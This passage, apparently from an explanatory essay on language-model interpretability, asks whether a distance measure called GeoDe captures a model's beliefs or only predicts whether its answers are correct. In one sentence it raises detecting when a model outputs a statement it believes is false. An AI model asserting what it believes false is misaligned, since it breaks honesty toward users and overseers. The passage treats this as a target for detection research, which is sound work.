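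GeoDe needs only this weaker reading. If a model is almost certain to name the wrong capital of Australia, teaching it to say "I don't know" may be reasonable because its answer would probably be wrong, even though it showed no sign of doubt before.

Whether distance measures belief or only predicts correctness matters most for questions whose answers nobody can check. If distance measured belief, a researcher could use it to find out what a model believes about a disputed economic theory, or to detect when the model outputs a statement it believes is false. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that a good measure of belief would eventually allow both. A predictor of correctness supports neither use, because its accuracy is known only for questions similar to those whose answers someone has already graded.
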